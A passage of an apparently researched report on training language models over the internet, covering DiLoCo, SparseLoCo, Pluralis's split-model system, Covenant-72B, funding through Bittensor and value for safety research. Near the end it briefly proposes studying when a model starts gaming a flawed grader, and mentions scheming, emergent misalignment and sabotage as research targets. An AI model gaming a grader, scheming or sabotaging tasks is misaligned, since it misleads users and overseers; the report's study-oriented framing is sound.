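It is uncertain whether a safety project could find volunteers. SETI@home and Folding@home each had a purpose that people could grasp at once, and the Bengali speakers were helping to build something for their own language. Repeatedly testing a small model is harder to get excited about. Some people may also object to training deliberately misaligned models on their own computers. BOINC lets volunteers refuse certain kinds of work, and a safety project could offer the same choice.

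Even a large group of volunteers would have trouble running the largest open models. One copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, stored at 4 bits per weight, would fill at least 59 home GPUs with 24 GB of memory each. Whenever one volunteer's machine was switched off, another would have to take over its part of the model. Downloading 24 GB of weights takes about half an hour at 100 megabits per second.

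## How can a model be trained over ordinary internet links?

The Bengali volunteers trained their model with data parallelism, which is also the usual way to train one model on many machines in a data center. Each machine holds a full copy of the model, and the machines average their gradients before each update. This keeps the copies identical, but no machine can start the next step until it has the average.

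Epoch AI estimates that machines training DeepSeek-V3, a 671-billion-parameter model, over home connections of 60 megabits per second (Mb/s) would need eight days for each exchange of data. At that rate, training would take about 5,000 years. In a data center, a training step can take less than a second. Over the home connections, the machines could finish each exchange within ten minutes only if the model had about 600 million parameters or fewer.

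Contributed machines also differ in speed, which faster connections would not fix. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, estimates that a T4, an older data-center GPU, needs about 0.3 seconds to process a batch of text that an RTX 3090 gaming GPU processes in about 0.05 seconds. If the 3090 had to wait for the T4 after each batch, it would be idle more than 80 percent of the time.

Machines can also drop out. When one fails, ordinary training programs stop and restart from the last saved copy of the model. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) note in *Agora* that Meta's training of Llama 3 405B on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. In their own public run, which had only about 60 outside machines at a time, one dropped out roughly every hour and a half.

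### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo, which Arthur Douillard and colleagues introduced in 2023, lets each machine train alone for a while before it exchanges anything. All machines start from the same weights θ. Each one takes H ordinary training steps on its own data, called inner steps, and ends up with slightly different weights θ_r. It then subtracts its new weights from the shared starting point:

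Δ_r = θ − θ_r

This difference is the pseudo-gradient. It sums up H steps of training in a single update, which takes no more space than one gradient. The machines average their pseudo-gradients to get Δ̄ and use it for a shared outer step:

m ← β × m + Δ̄

θ ← θ − α × (Δ̄ + β × m)

Here α sets the size of the step. The momentum m is a running total of earlier updates, which shrink by the factor β each round, and it keeps the model moving in directions shared by many rounds' updates. *Communication Efficient LLM Pre-Training with SparseLoCo* (Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues, 2025) reports that removing momentum from DiLoCo raised the loss from 2.76 to 2.87 in a test with a 512-million-parameter model. The loss measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and this increase means that the model gives the correct token about 10 percent less probability on average.

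Douillard's team used up to 500 inner steps between synchronizations with only a small loss of quality, according to Epoch AI. That cuts the traffic 500-fold, but training DeepSeek-V3 over home connections would still require about ten years of communication.

DiLoCo is not mathematically equivalent to ordinary training. Each copy of the model adapts to its own data between exchanges, and the average of several separately trained copies is usually worse than one model trained on all the data. Beton, Howes and colleagues warn in *Improving the Efficiency of Distributed Training using Sparse Parameter Averaging* that with too many training steps between exchanges, the copies drift too far apart.

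Training with DiLoCo becomes less efficient as nodes are added. Epoch AI calculates that going from one node to eight affects quality as much as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5, so eight nodes provide the effective compute of about five. If each further doubling also raises the compute needed by about 14 percent, a network of 10,000 nodes would need six times as much compute as a data center for the same result. Nobody has tested DiLoCo with close to that many nodes.

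DiLoCo's disadvantage against ordinary training may shrink as models grow. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025) reports that DiLoCo with two or more copies did worse than ordinary training at most model sizes, but two copies did better at 4 and 10 billion parameters. A single copy using the outer step did better than ordinary training at every size, even though it had no other copy to exchange with. The outer step therefore seems to help training by itself, which offsets some of the harm from drift. These results are encouraging for a partnership of two universities, but they provide little evidence about a network of hundreds of machines.

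In the streaming version of DiLoCo, machines also keep training while they exchange the model one part at a time. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) combines this with 4-bit messages and compares two and four copies of models with 35 million to 1 billion parameters. Epoch AI estimates that the combination reduces the bandwidth needed about 100-fold.

### Sending less each time

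A pseudo-gradient normally takes 32 bits per weight. Quantization can cut this to 8 or 4, as it does for stored weights. Sparsification omits most of the entries. In the top-k version, a machine sends only the k largest entries and their positions.

Top-k alone would lose any small but steady change, because that change would never be among the largest. Error feedback corrects this by having each machine store what it did not send and add it to its next update, so small changes accumulate until they are large enough to send.

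SparseLoCo combines these ideas with DiLoCo's inner steps. Each machine trains alone for H steps and computes its pseudo-gradient as before:

Δ_r = θ − θ_r

It adds the leftovers from earlier rounds, e_r, after reducing them slightly by the factor β:

s_r = β × e_r + Δ_r

It selects the largest entries and rounds them with the quantizer Q. The result is the message it sends:

Δ̂_r = Q(Top-k(s_r))

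Whatever the message leaves out, including rounding errors, becomes the new store of leftovers:

e_r ← s_r − Δ̂_r

Finally, every machine averages the messages from all R machines and updates the shared weights:

θ ← θ − α × (Δ̂_1 + … + Δ̂_R) / R

Suppose one weight's pseudo-gradient is 1 in every round, and the machine sends only entries above 3. With β at 0.95, the accumulated total is 1, then 1.95, then 2.85, then 3.71, so the machine sends the change in the fourth round. Without decay, the total would have been 4.

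SparseLoCo leaves out DiLoCo's momentum because the store of leftovers already accumulates past updates, which has much the same effect. When Sarfi and colleagues added momentum back, the loss rose from 2.72 to 3.39.

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, used SparseLoCo to train a 72-billion-parameter model with an exchange every 30 steps. They divided the weights into blocks of 4,096 and sent the 64 largest entries from each block. Each entry took 2 bits for its value and 12 bits for its position, since 12 bits can number 4,096 places. For one block, this gives:

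uncompressed: 4,096 × 32 = 131,072 bits

compressed: 64 × (2 + 12) = 896 bits

compression: 131,072 / 896 ≈ 146

Compression shrinks a full update for 72 billion weights from 288 GB to about 2 GB. Positions take up more of that space than values do. In theory, a more compact code could store each position in about 7.4 bits and make the compressed update a third smaller. Lidin and colleagues found that such a code slowed the system down too much, although Sarfi and colleagues report one with negligible delay.

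### How fast a connection does this need?

Lidin and colleagues report that 20 participants needed an average of 70 seconds for each exchange, after 20 minutes of computing. The GPUs were therefore busy about 94.5 percent of the time. The reported bandwidth limits of 110 Mb/s for uploading and 500 Mb/s for downloading apply to each node, meaning a participant's whole server with at least eight GPUs.

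These figures are inconsistent. Uploading 2 GB at 110 Mb/s takes 143 seconds, and downloading the other 19 participants' updates at 500 Mb/s takes ten minutes. If the limits applied to each of eight GPUs, the transfers would take about 18 and 75 seconds, which is much closer to the reported time. But Lidin's team does not say the limits were per GPU, and neither does Sarfi's, which gives the same limits for a similar test.

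Moving this much data in 70 seconds requires an upload speed of about 225 Mb/s and a download speed of about 4,300 Mb/s. A university may have such a connection, but few homes do. Under the stated limits, the GPUs would be busy about two-thirds of the time, so the method would still work, but more slowly.

Downloads also grow with the number of participants. In ordinary averaging, machines can add up gradients as they pass them along, so each machine handles about two gradients' worth of data however many take part. SparseLoCo's messages contain different positions, so their sum is longer than any one message. In this system, each participant downloads all the messages separately. With 100 participants, the downloads would take about 52 minutes at 500 Mb/s. Sarfi and colleagues suggest adding up overlapping positions along the way, which would slow this growth.

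### What compression costs in quality

Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods on their 512-million-parameter model with different numbers of machines. The table gives the final loss, where lower is better, and uses the best of several compression levels for SparseLoCo:

| Method | Steps between exchanges | 8 machines | 16 machines | 32 machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1 | 2.69 | 2.69 | 2.69 |
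| DiLoCo | 15 | 2.76 | 2.77 | 2.82 |
| SparseLoCo | 15 | 2.70 | 2.74 | 2.77 |
| DiLoCo | 100 | 2.87 | 2.94 | 3.05 |
| SparseLoCo | 100 | 2.82 | 2.88 | 3.02 |

With eight machines and frequent exchanges, SparseLoCo nearly matched ordinary training while sending only about 3 percent of the entries. It did better than DiLoCo throughout, so compression did little harm here. Exchanging less often and adding machines did more harm.

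The messages can only shrink so far. Rounding values to 2 bits had almost no effect, but rounding them to 1 bit ruined the model, with a loss of 4.98. Choosing random entries instead of the largest raised the loss from 2.72 to 2.98.

The savings from exchanging updates less often and from sending fewer entries don't simply multiply. After more inner steps, important changes are spread over more of the weights, so each message has to include more entries. In a longer test with 250 steps between exchanges, SparseLoCo had a loss of 2.97 when it sent 3 percent of the entries, worse than DiLoCo's 2.77. It had to send 25 percent to reach 2.74.

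All these models are small. The 72-billion-parameter run shows that SparseLoCo can work at a much larger scale, but nobody trained the same model on the same data in a data center, so the run does not show how much the method reduced the model's quality.

### Splitting the model between machines

With SparseLoCo's settings, uploading all the updates for a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 would take about seven months at 60 Mb/s, instead of thousands of years. But each participant trains a full copy of the model, which would require around 10,700 GB of fast memory at 16 bytes per weight. A server with eight H100s could help train a model of at most 40 billion parameters, and a 24 GB home GPU one of about a billion. Lidin and colleagues asked each participant for at least eight B200s, Nvidia's successor to the H100.

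Pipeline parallelism avoids this by giving each machine only some of the layers, called a stage, as the Petals network does. Activations pass forward from stage to stage, and in training, gradients then pass back.

For each token, a machine has to send one activation, whose length equals the model's width. The stage's layers contain about 12 × width² weights each, and each weight takes part in two operations, which gives:

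computation per token ≈ 24 × layers in the stage × width²

numbers sent per token ≈ width

operations per number sent ≈ 24 × layers in the stage × width

Doubling the width therefore doubles the traffic but quadruples the computation. Engineers call this the square-cube law, and it means larger models keep GPUs busy for longer between messages. Adding more stages weakens the advantage, because the data makes more trips and each trip takes time even on a fast connection.

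Pluralis's latest model has a width of 5,120 and four layers in most stages, so a machine performs about 490,000 operations for each number it sends. A 200 Mb/s connection carries about 6 million 32-bit numbers per second, which limits the machine to about 3 × 10¹² operations per second, 1 percent of what an H100 achieves in practice. The traffic has to shrink about a hundredfold to keep the GPU busy.

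Pluralis achieves this by changing the model. In a standard language model, each layer adds its output to a running sum of 5,120 numbers per token. Pluralis restricts what the layers can add. It builds the matrix W that produces each layer's output from two thinner ones:

W = Z × Uᵀ

Training adjusts Z, which is different in every layer. The matrix U has only about 51 columns and is the same throughout the model. Everything the layers add is therefore a combination of the same 51 directions, and a machine can describe it with 51 numbers:

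message = (running sum − fixed part) × U

running sum = message × Uᵀ + fixed part

The fixed part depends only on the token and its position, so both machines already have it. For a text of 4,096 tokens, the message shrinks from 671 megabits to about 7 megabits. Sending it at 200 Mb/s takes 0.03 seconds instead of more than 3 seconds.

The receiving machine can reconstruct the running sum exactly, so Pluralis calls the compression lossless. But the restriction produces a different model, with about 8.6 billion trainable weights where an ordinary model of the same shape would have about 12 billion. Snewin cites an earlier Pluralis paper that found similar performance to standard models at 8 billion parameters. Interpretability researchers would still have reason for caution, because a model whose layers exchange data through 51 directions may organize information differently from an ordinary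 one.

The restriction can also conflict with other parts of the design. Pluralis's engineers found that a common way of stabilizing training moved the layers' outputs outside the shared directions and broke the compression. They fixed this by freezing some of the model's scaling factors, which had little or no effect on training.

### How Agora keeps a split model running

When a model is split across machines, losing one machine means losing the layers it holds. Agora, Pluralis's current training system, therefore keeps several copies of each stage on different machines. It also separates the machines that compute, called workers, from small programs called trainers, which route data and need no GPU.

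A trainer sends a text to a worker that holds the first stage of the model's layers, receives the activations, and forwards them to a worker in the next stage. It tracks how much work each worker has received relative to its speed and chooses the worker with the least. Fast workers therefore get more texts, and no worker waits for a slower one in the same stage to finish. Workers announce themselves every 30 seconds. If one fails, the trainers temporarily avoid it and send texts to another worker in the same stage.

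Gradients have to return to the worker that processed the text in the forward pass, because copies of a stage diverge between exchanges and a gradient from another copy would not quite match. To save memory, workers do not keep intermediate results between the forward and backward passes. The trainer stores the activations it passed to each worker and sends them again, and the worker repeats its forward computation before computing the gradient.

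Pluralis's earlier system averaged gradients after every step, so every worker had to wait for the exchange. Agora averages weights instead. A gradient is useful only for the step that produced it, but weights change slowly, so a slightly late average is still useful. Every 20 steps, the workers in a stage average 5 percent of their weights in the background, and after 400 steps they have covered all of them. Each worker has meanwhile continued training, so it adds only the correction and keeps its recent progress:

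weights ← current weights + (average − weights when the exchange began)

A new worker downloads its stage of the model from a saved copy, which is out of date by the time the download finishes. For 400 steps it receives averages without contributing to them. It then processes texts for another 100 steps to build up its record of recent gradients before its weights count toward the averages. A worker that fails two of its last three averaging rounds shuts itself down, because its weights have probably drifted too far.

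Agora still depended on Pluralis in its public test. The company ran the first and last stages, and only its machines computed the averages, so that an unreliable contributor could not spoil a round. Contributors needed a GPU with at least 24 GB of memory, 80 GB of RAM and a download speed of 200 Mb/s. By the team's worst-case estimate, a machine has to send and receive data at 113 Mb/s or more, nearly twice the typical home upload speed that Epoch AI assumes.

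For each unit of available GPU power, the system processed 63 percent as many tokens as a standard program training a similar model on H100s. The final loss was 2.41. The public run lasted 60,000 steps. A comparison run on a dedicated cluster had a slightly lower loss over the 27,000 steps it ran. It used the same restricted model and averaging method, so it measures only the effect of unreliable machines, not how much better an ordinary model might have been.

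In smaller tests with 1-billion-parameter models, training tolerated tenfold differences between machines. Model quality fell only when fewer than about 85 percent of the workers took part in the averaging.

### Why reinforcement learning is easier to spread out

In reinforcement learning, machines can generate the model's attempts at each problem without exchanging data with each other. Each machine sends back only the text of its attempts, about 4 kilobytes per 1,000-token attempt. In the earlier example with 64 problems and 16 attempts at each, a whole round comes to about 4 megabytes, while a single uncompressed gradient for the same 32-billion-parameter model takes 128 gigabytes.

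Machines that only generate attempts need about an eighth of the memory that training takes, because they run the model without training it. But they need new weights as training proceeds. Downloading all 64 GB takes about 85 minutes at 100 Mb/s, and in synchronous reinforcement learning every machine would have to wait for the download. In asynchronous reinforcement learning, machines keep generating attempts with the weights they have, which are often two to five steps behind the current model. If each step took 20 minutes, an 85-minute download would last just over four steps, which is within that range.

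Old attempts differ slightly from what the current model would write, so the training machines run the current model over each attempt before using it, which adds computation. Epoch AI doesn't estimate how much the delay reduces final quality, so this loss is harder to judge than DiLoCo's.

Prime Intellect used this method for INTELLECT-2, in which more than 800 nodes generated attempts for a 32-billion-parameter model. The system discarded groups of attempts that had all scored equally well, because the model learns by comparing better attempts with worse ones. Discarding them meant generating more attempts for each update, and generation used four times as much compute as training. About 80 percent of the computing could therefore run on machines with no fast connection between them. The other 20 percent still needed machines with enough memory to update the weights.

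### Which combinations remain untested

INTELLECT-1, an earlier Prime Intellect model with 10 billion parameters, used only DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and 8-bit messages. Epoch AI calculates that 4-bit messages containing a quarter of the entries would allow a model eight times as large to be trained over the same connections. Such a model would also need about eight times as much text, so the run could use 64 times as much compute. Exchanging parts of the model during training might allow a model twice that size.

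Lidin's run has since confirmed part of this calculation, with a model seven times the size of INTELLECT-1. Evidence for combining more of the methods comes from much smaller models. Sarfi and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter model on eight machines using SparseLoCo with streaming exchanges, and reached the same loss with a third of the peak traffic. They also tested the combination on a mixture-of-experts model with only 645 million parameters.

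*Heterogeneous Low-Bandwidth Pre-Training of LLMs* (2026) applies SparseLoCo to each stage of a split model and compresses the activations as Pluralis does. This would let a participant with one large server train alongside several people who split a copy of the model across their smaller machines. In models with 178 million to 1 billion parameters, the combination reduced performance only modestly. Results were better when only some copies used compressed activations, so participants with fast internal connections can leave theirs uncompressed.

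How many participants these methods can support is as uncertain as how large a model they can train. Sarfi's controlled comparisons stopped at 32 machines, and Lidin's run combined updates from at most 20 participants at a time. Pluralis split its model among more machines, but each stage had at most about 16 copies. The team decided against adding more copies of the slowest stage. More copies would have processed text faster, but the team expected them to drift further apart, which would slow learning by more than the extra speed could offset.

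## How large and how good are the models trained this way?

The table covers the four best-documented models that developers have pretrained over the internet. It also includes INTELLECT-2, for which Prime Intellect used scattered machines only for reinforcement learning. The figures for INTELLECT-2 come from Epoch AI, those for Pluralis-8B from Avraham and colleagues, and the rest from Lidin and colleagues. The compute column applies the rule of six operations per parameter per token. For Covenant-72B, this gives:

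6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP

The last column gives the estimated cost of doing the same work on H100s rented at $3 an hour and running at 30 percent of peak speed. The projects' actual costs were different.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Machines at one time | Compute (FLOP) | Same work on rented H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Up to 14 approved nodes with 112 H100s | 6 × 10²² | $170,000 |
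| Consilience 40B (2025) | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Approved nodes only | 2.9 × 10²³ | $800,000 |
| INTELLECT-2 (2025) | 32 billion | Reinforcement learning only | More than 800 nodes took part | – | – |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72.7 billion | 1.1 trillion | About 17 nodes with at least eight B200s each | 4.8 × 10²³ | $1.3 million |
| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | About 61 outside nodes and 44 of the company's own | 2.6 × 10²² | $72,000 |

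The team measured 3.08 × 10²² FLOP for Pluralis-8B, about a fifth more than the rule gives, because the rule leaves out some operations. Four servers with eight H100s each could have done that much computation in the 40 days the run lasted.

Covenant-72B was the largest pretraining run conducted over the internet when Lidin's team described it in March 2026, and no larger one seems to have finished since. It is small compared with ordinary training runs. Alibaba used about three and a half times as much compute to train Qwen3-8B, a model one-ninth the size, and the open project Marin 535B planned to use more than five times as much, according to Huxiu's *535B大模型“直播”训练三个月* (2026). Frontier runs are far larger. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a hypothetical run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP as 100 times larger than xAI's Grok 4, the largest run at the time,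 which puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a thousand times the compute used for Covenant-72B.

INTELLECT-2 is different because it started from QwQ-32B, an open-weight model that Alibaba had already trained, so most of its abilities presumably came from Alibaba's training. Prime Intellect's next model, INTELLECT-3, also combined fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a larger scale, but the company trained it in one place.

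### Whose machines were they?

Anyone could join the Covenant-72B run without approval, but each participant needed eight B200 data-center GPUs, which few individuals own. An average of 16.9 participants contributed to each update, so the model trained on about 135 GPUs at a time. Participants exchanged their updates through storage they rented from one company, Cloudflare.

Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 different peers over the whole run. They call this a minimum because accounts on the network can change owners. But one owner could have run several accounts, so there may have been fewer participants than accounts. The run is best understood as a partnership of small data centers whose owners did not have to know each other.

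Pluralis-8B came closer to the popular idea of decentralized training. To test its system under difficult conditions, the company admitted only consumer and professional graphics cards, plus one data-center model, the L40S. Of the 330 outside nodes that took part, 55 percent had an RTX 4090 or RTX 5090, both gaming cards. By late June, the two cards' share of the outside machines online had fallen to about 40 percent, and the L40S was the most common model.

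Many of these machines were probably not in homes. The median node had 504 GB of ordinary memory (RAM), many times what a home computer has, and a download speed of 703 Mb/s. Some contributors may have used workstations at their jobs or rented servers by the hour.

Pluralis also did much of the work itself. It ran the first 5,000 of the 60,000 training steps entirely on its own machines. After that, it used 24 of its nodes for the first and last stages of the model, which hold 12 of the 32 layers, and four more in each of the five middle stages. If the machines in each stage shared the work equally, outsiders did slightly less than half of the computation after the run opened to them.

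Other companies use similar methods to link machines they already control, as Core Automation did in its two-site run in November 2026. This gives outside researchers no additional computing power, however well the connection between the sites works.

### How good are they?

Lidin and colleagues tested Covenant-72B against two earlier internet-trained models and two models of similar size from ordinary clusters: K2, from the open research project LLM360, and Meta's Llama 2 70B. The scores are percentages of correct answers, without any worked examples in the prompt:

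| Test | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience 40B | Covenant-72B | K2 | Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 53.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 82.9 | 84.3 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a word refers to) | 63.3 | 57.0 | 75.9 | 76.4 | 80.4 |

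Covenant-72B is clearly the best of the three internet-trained models and roughly level with K2. It was trained with about 12 percent less compute than K2 and 43 percent less than Llama 2 70B, so training over the internet does not seem to have made it much worse.

Comparing Covenant-72B with K2 and Llama 2 70B cannot show how much decentralized training harmed its performance, because the models also learned from different data. Near the end of training, the Covenant-72B team switched from ordinary web text to a selected mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics. This phase used only 14 billion tokens, little more than 1 percent of the total, but it raised the MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1, while scores on several simpler tests fell slightly. Without this phase, Covenant-72B would have scored below both other models on MMLU instead of above them.

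The results for Consilience 40B also suggest that compute alone does not determine quality. It used nearly five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all seven tests in the comparison, and on MMLU it did no better than guessing. Its developer, Nous Research, used a different training method and different data. Lidin's team also tested the model from its first run, while the project was still under way.

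The team then fine-tuned Covenant-72B as a chat assistant, outside the network. It scored 64.7 percent on a test of following instructions, compared with 45.5 and 40.7 percent for the chat versions of K2 and Llama 2 70B. It solved 26.3 percent of a set of competition mathematics problems, while they solved 19.1 and 10.7 percent. It did worse than both on two tests of multi-step reasoning.

Matching Llama 2, a 2023 model, in 2026 is an achievement for the training method, but it does not make Covenant-72B competitive. Developers of current open-weight models train them to reason at length and to carry out long tasks with tools, but Lidin and colleagues deliberately left reasoning examples out of the fine-tuning data. Their chat model was trained on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. An agent that adds 2,000 tokens to its record at each step would exceed that length after about four steps. Covenant-72B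 is therefore of little use for studying evaluation gaming or sabotage during long tasks.

Epoch AI estimated that INTELLECT-1 scores about 98 on Epoch's general index of capabilities, close to Qwen2.5-Coder 1.5B. That model came out around the same time and used a similar amount of compute, which suggests that decentralization wasted little of INTELLECT-1's training compute. But the Qwen model needs only about a seventh of the memory for the same ability.

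Pluralis-8B is harder to compare with other models. Its main published measure of quality is its final loss, 2.41, and loss depends on the text and on how a model splits it into tokens, which differ for most other models. Pluralis also planned the learning rate for 154,900 training steps, enough to read the whole 1.3-trillion-token dataset once, but stopped after 60,000, when the rate was still more than 60 percent of its peak. Lowering the rate further towards the end of training usually improves a model, so the final loss probably understates what the method can achieve.

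### Will internet training catch up?

In December 2025, Epoch AI forecast that decentralized training was unlikely to reach the frontier this decade. It concluded that much larger runs were technically possible and that the main obstacle would be getting enough machines.

Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year. Frontier runs had recently grown about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of four each year:

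years to catch up = log(gap) / log(20 / 5)

A gap of 1,000 gives five years. Epoch AI's own figure is five and a half, which would mean catching up in 2031.

Epoch AI used two existing networks to estimate how much computing a decentralized training project might attract. The lower estimate is the 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP that Folding@home's network could have supplied in 100 days at its peak. The upper estimate is based on Bitcoin, whose miners run specialized computers in return for newly issued currency. Their equipment was worth roughly $30 billion, which would buy an AI data center that draws a gigawatt of power, enough for a training run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

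From these comparisons, Epoch AI estimated that decentralized networks could become 30 to 3,000 times as powerful and, with longer runs, could train models with 50 to 5,000 times as much compute as before. It concluded that the rapid growth could last three to six years. But at 20-fold a year, runs would become 50 times larger in 1.3 years and 5,000 times larger in 2.8. By Epoch AI's own assumptions, growth would slow before decentralized training caught up with the frontier. Even a run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would use only six times the compute of Grok 4, and frontier runs growing fivefold a year would pass that size in little more than a year.

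The forecast also assumes that that many contributors would be willing to join. About 15.7 million H100-equivalents of AI chips existed when Epoch AI wrote, while the largest data centers held about 300,000. Many chips may be idle some of the time, but their owners would have to prefer contributing them to a decentralized project over renting them out or using them for something else.

Growth since then has been much slower than the trend of 20-fold a year. Covenant-72B used eight times as much compute as INTELLECT-1, whose developers had published their report 15 months earlier. Compute therefore grew about fivefold a year, the same rate as at the frontier. If nothing larger has followed, the rate over the two years to December 2026 is less than threefold a year. Had the trend continued, the largest run would now be about 2.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 50 times the size of Covenant-72B. Two runs are weak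 evidence of a trend, and one large project could change these estimates. But if frontier runs have kept growing fivefold a year, the gap is now about 5,000-fold rather than 1,000-fold.

Epoch AI may also have overestimated the network behind Covenant-72B. It put the effective speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, a three-hundredth of a frontier data center's. Lidin and colleagues report 6,190 rounds of training. At just over 21 minutes each, these would take 91 days without interruptions, so the average speed was at most:

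4.8 × 10²³ / 7.9 million seconds ≈ 6 × 10¹⁶ operations per second

That is about a fifteenth of Epoch AI's figure, which is close to the maximum 8-bit speed of 200 B200s. Epoch AI may have counted the chips' theoretical capacity instead of the computation they did in training. Lidin's team capped the Covenant-72B run at 20 peers. Matching Grok 4 in 100 days would take about 16,000 peers like these, even if adding peers did not make training less efficient.

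Developers also turn machines away. Pluralis allowed about 60 outside nodes at a time, and people at 612 internet addresses tried to join. It admitted 208 of them at least once, after a median wait of 5.8 hours. Because machines retried automatically, its software received 3.3 million requests, and it rejected nearly nine in ten of them because the run was full. Better methods for coordinating many machines would therefore have allowed a larger run with contributors who were already waiting. Even with three times as many machines, though, Pluralis-8B would still have been a small run.

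### Who pays the contributors?

Covenant AI paid its peers through Bittensor, a cryptocurrency network that hosts many AI projects, called subnets. Bittensor regularly issues new tokens and divides them among the subnets. In the Covenant-72B subnet, a program scored each peer's updates partly by how much they improved the model, and the scores determined the peers' rewards.

The payments had to cover the cost of the peers' hardware. If a B200 rents for $4 an hour, a peer with eight of them spends about $770 a day, or $70,000 over 91 days. The network also kept more peers running than it could use, so that it could replace those that dropped out. On average, 24.4 peers submitted updates in each round, and the network used updates from 16.9 of them. At the same rental price, all the active peers together would have spent about $1.7 million, including $500,000 on unused updates. A laboratory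 with its own cluster needs far fewer spare machines.

The network had fewer peers than Lidin and colleagues had expected. The remaining peers needed longer to process the planned amount of text, so the team had to hold the learning rate steady for 13,500 steps in the middle of training. The computing power available to a token-funded project can change during training, and the organizers have to adjust the training when it does.

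On April 9, 2026, soon after the model's release, Covenant AI announced that it was leaving Bittensor. Its founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling a network promoted as having no single controller. Dare said Steeves had suspended token payments to Covenant AI's subnets, taken away its control of its community channels, and pressured it by selling large amounts of tokens. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that the price of Bittensor's token, TAO, fell 15 percent within two hours, from $338 to $285.

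Steeves denied that Bittensor was centralized but apologized for holders' losses, according to MEXC's *Bittensor Co-Founder Apologizes as Covenant AI Exit Sends $TAO Crashing* (2026). Contributors began reviving Covenant AI's three subnets from their open-source code, and Steeves proposed requiring subnet owners to lock up tokens as a sign of commitment. Dare said Covenant AI would continue decentralized training elsewhere.

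Whoever is right about Steeves, the dispute shows that open participation does not guarantee independence. Anyone with suitable hardware could join the run, but the organizers depended on a payment system they did not control. A safety project funded this way would also depend on the cryptocurrency market. TAO fell 10.9 percent in one day in November 2026, which *TAO's 10.9% Slide Looks Like a Liquidity Exit* (Brooks, 2026) attributes mainly to a wider sell-off. Contributors pay for electricity and rented GPUs in ordinary money, so a fall in the token's price can make their work unprofitable even when the project is going well.

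Pluralis instead wants the people who train a model to own it together and share in its value. To make this possible, Avraham and colleagues want to stop anyone from obtaining the complete weights and selling the model independently. Each contributor already holds only one stage of the model, and a proposed extension would prevent anyone from extracting the weights from the network.

That plan could pay for larger runs without a volatile token, but it would make the resulting models much less useful to safety researchers. As with closed models, researchers could not fine-tune them or use them for interpretability work unless the network offered those functions.

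### What do these models offer safety research?

Pretraining gives researchers control over the data a model is trained on. To test whether stories about scheming AI systems make a model more likely to scheme, they could train one model on ordinary web text and another on the same text without those stories. They can't do this with a downloaded model, because its developer has already chosen the data. The results could help explain where the personas behind emergent misalignment come from.

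But this kind of experiment rarely needs an internet-wide network. Training a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 110 H100-hours, or $330 at the assumed price. A group could train more than 200 such models for the rental cost of the work in Pluralis-8B, enough to repeat each comparison many times. Training two models with 8 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens each would cost about $43,000 in total and occupy an eight-GPU server for two and a half months, which is within reach of a well-funded university group.

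Internet runs are also poorly suited to controlled comparisons. Machines join and leave unpredictably, so nobody can repeat a run exactly. The Covenant-72B team changed the learning rate when too few peers took part, then changed the size of the shared updates when progress slowed. If two runs used different data and were also adjusted differently during training, it would be hard to tell which differences between the models came from the data.

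If a model's intermediate versions, or checkpoints, are released, one group can pay for the training and many others can study the results. Covenant AI released checkpoints from during and after pretraining under a license that permits almost any use. Most of the training text came from a public dataset. At 16 bits, each checkpoint takes about 145 GB and fits on two H100s. A researcher could use them to find out when during training a 72-billion-parameter model develops a pattern that distinguishes true statements from false ones, and whether this happens earlier or later than in smaller models.

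Researchers already had such material from ordinary training runs, though, because LLM360 and the developers of Olmo, Pythia and BLOOM have published data, code, training records or intermediate versions of their models. K2 performs about as well as Covenant-72B and was trained more conventionally, so findings about it are more likely to apply to other models. Covenant-72B is another large model with public checkpoints, and researchers can use it to check whether training over the internet changes a model's internal structure.

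For most other safety research, stronger open-weight models are the better choice. Their developers have already spent far more on training than any decentralized project can, and the weights are free to download. A group with $1.3 million would learn more about dangerous abilities by testing and retraining models such as GLM-5.2 and Kimi K2.5 than by pretraining another Covenant-72B.

Reinforcement learning over the internet is more promising because it can start from a strong open-weight model. A safety group could train such a model using a grader with known flaws and save a checkpoint every few steps. It could then measure when the model began to aim for a high score from the grader instead of what the user wanted, much as Apollo Research and OpenAI did with checkpoints of o3. In a network like INTELLECT-2's, contributors could supply most of the computing, and the group would need its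 own cluster only to update the weights.

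## How much do national research clouds offer?

Governments also offer free use of large machines with fast connections between their GPUs. How useful these machines are to a safety researcher depends on who may apply, how long approval takes and how much computing time each project gets.

### One application for many American machines

The U.S. National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. The pilot mostly allocates time on supercomputers that universities and federal laboratories already run for many sciences, along with services that companies donate.

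CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, estimated in 2024 that NAIRR's first machines together matched about 5,000 H100s. But 87.5 percent of that capacity belonged to Summit, a supercomputer due to close that October. The rest matched only about 600 H100s, and many of the machines were already close to capacity. The computing time NAIRR had allocated to projects by then would have provided 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP at full speed. At 30 percent of peak speed, it would have provided enough compute for about two Covenant-72B training runs, divided among all the projects.

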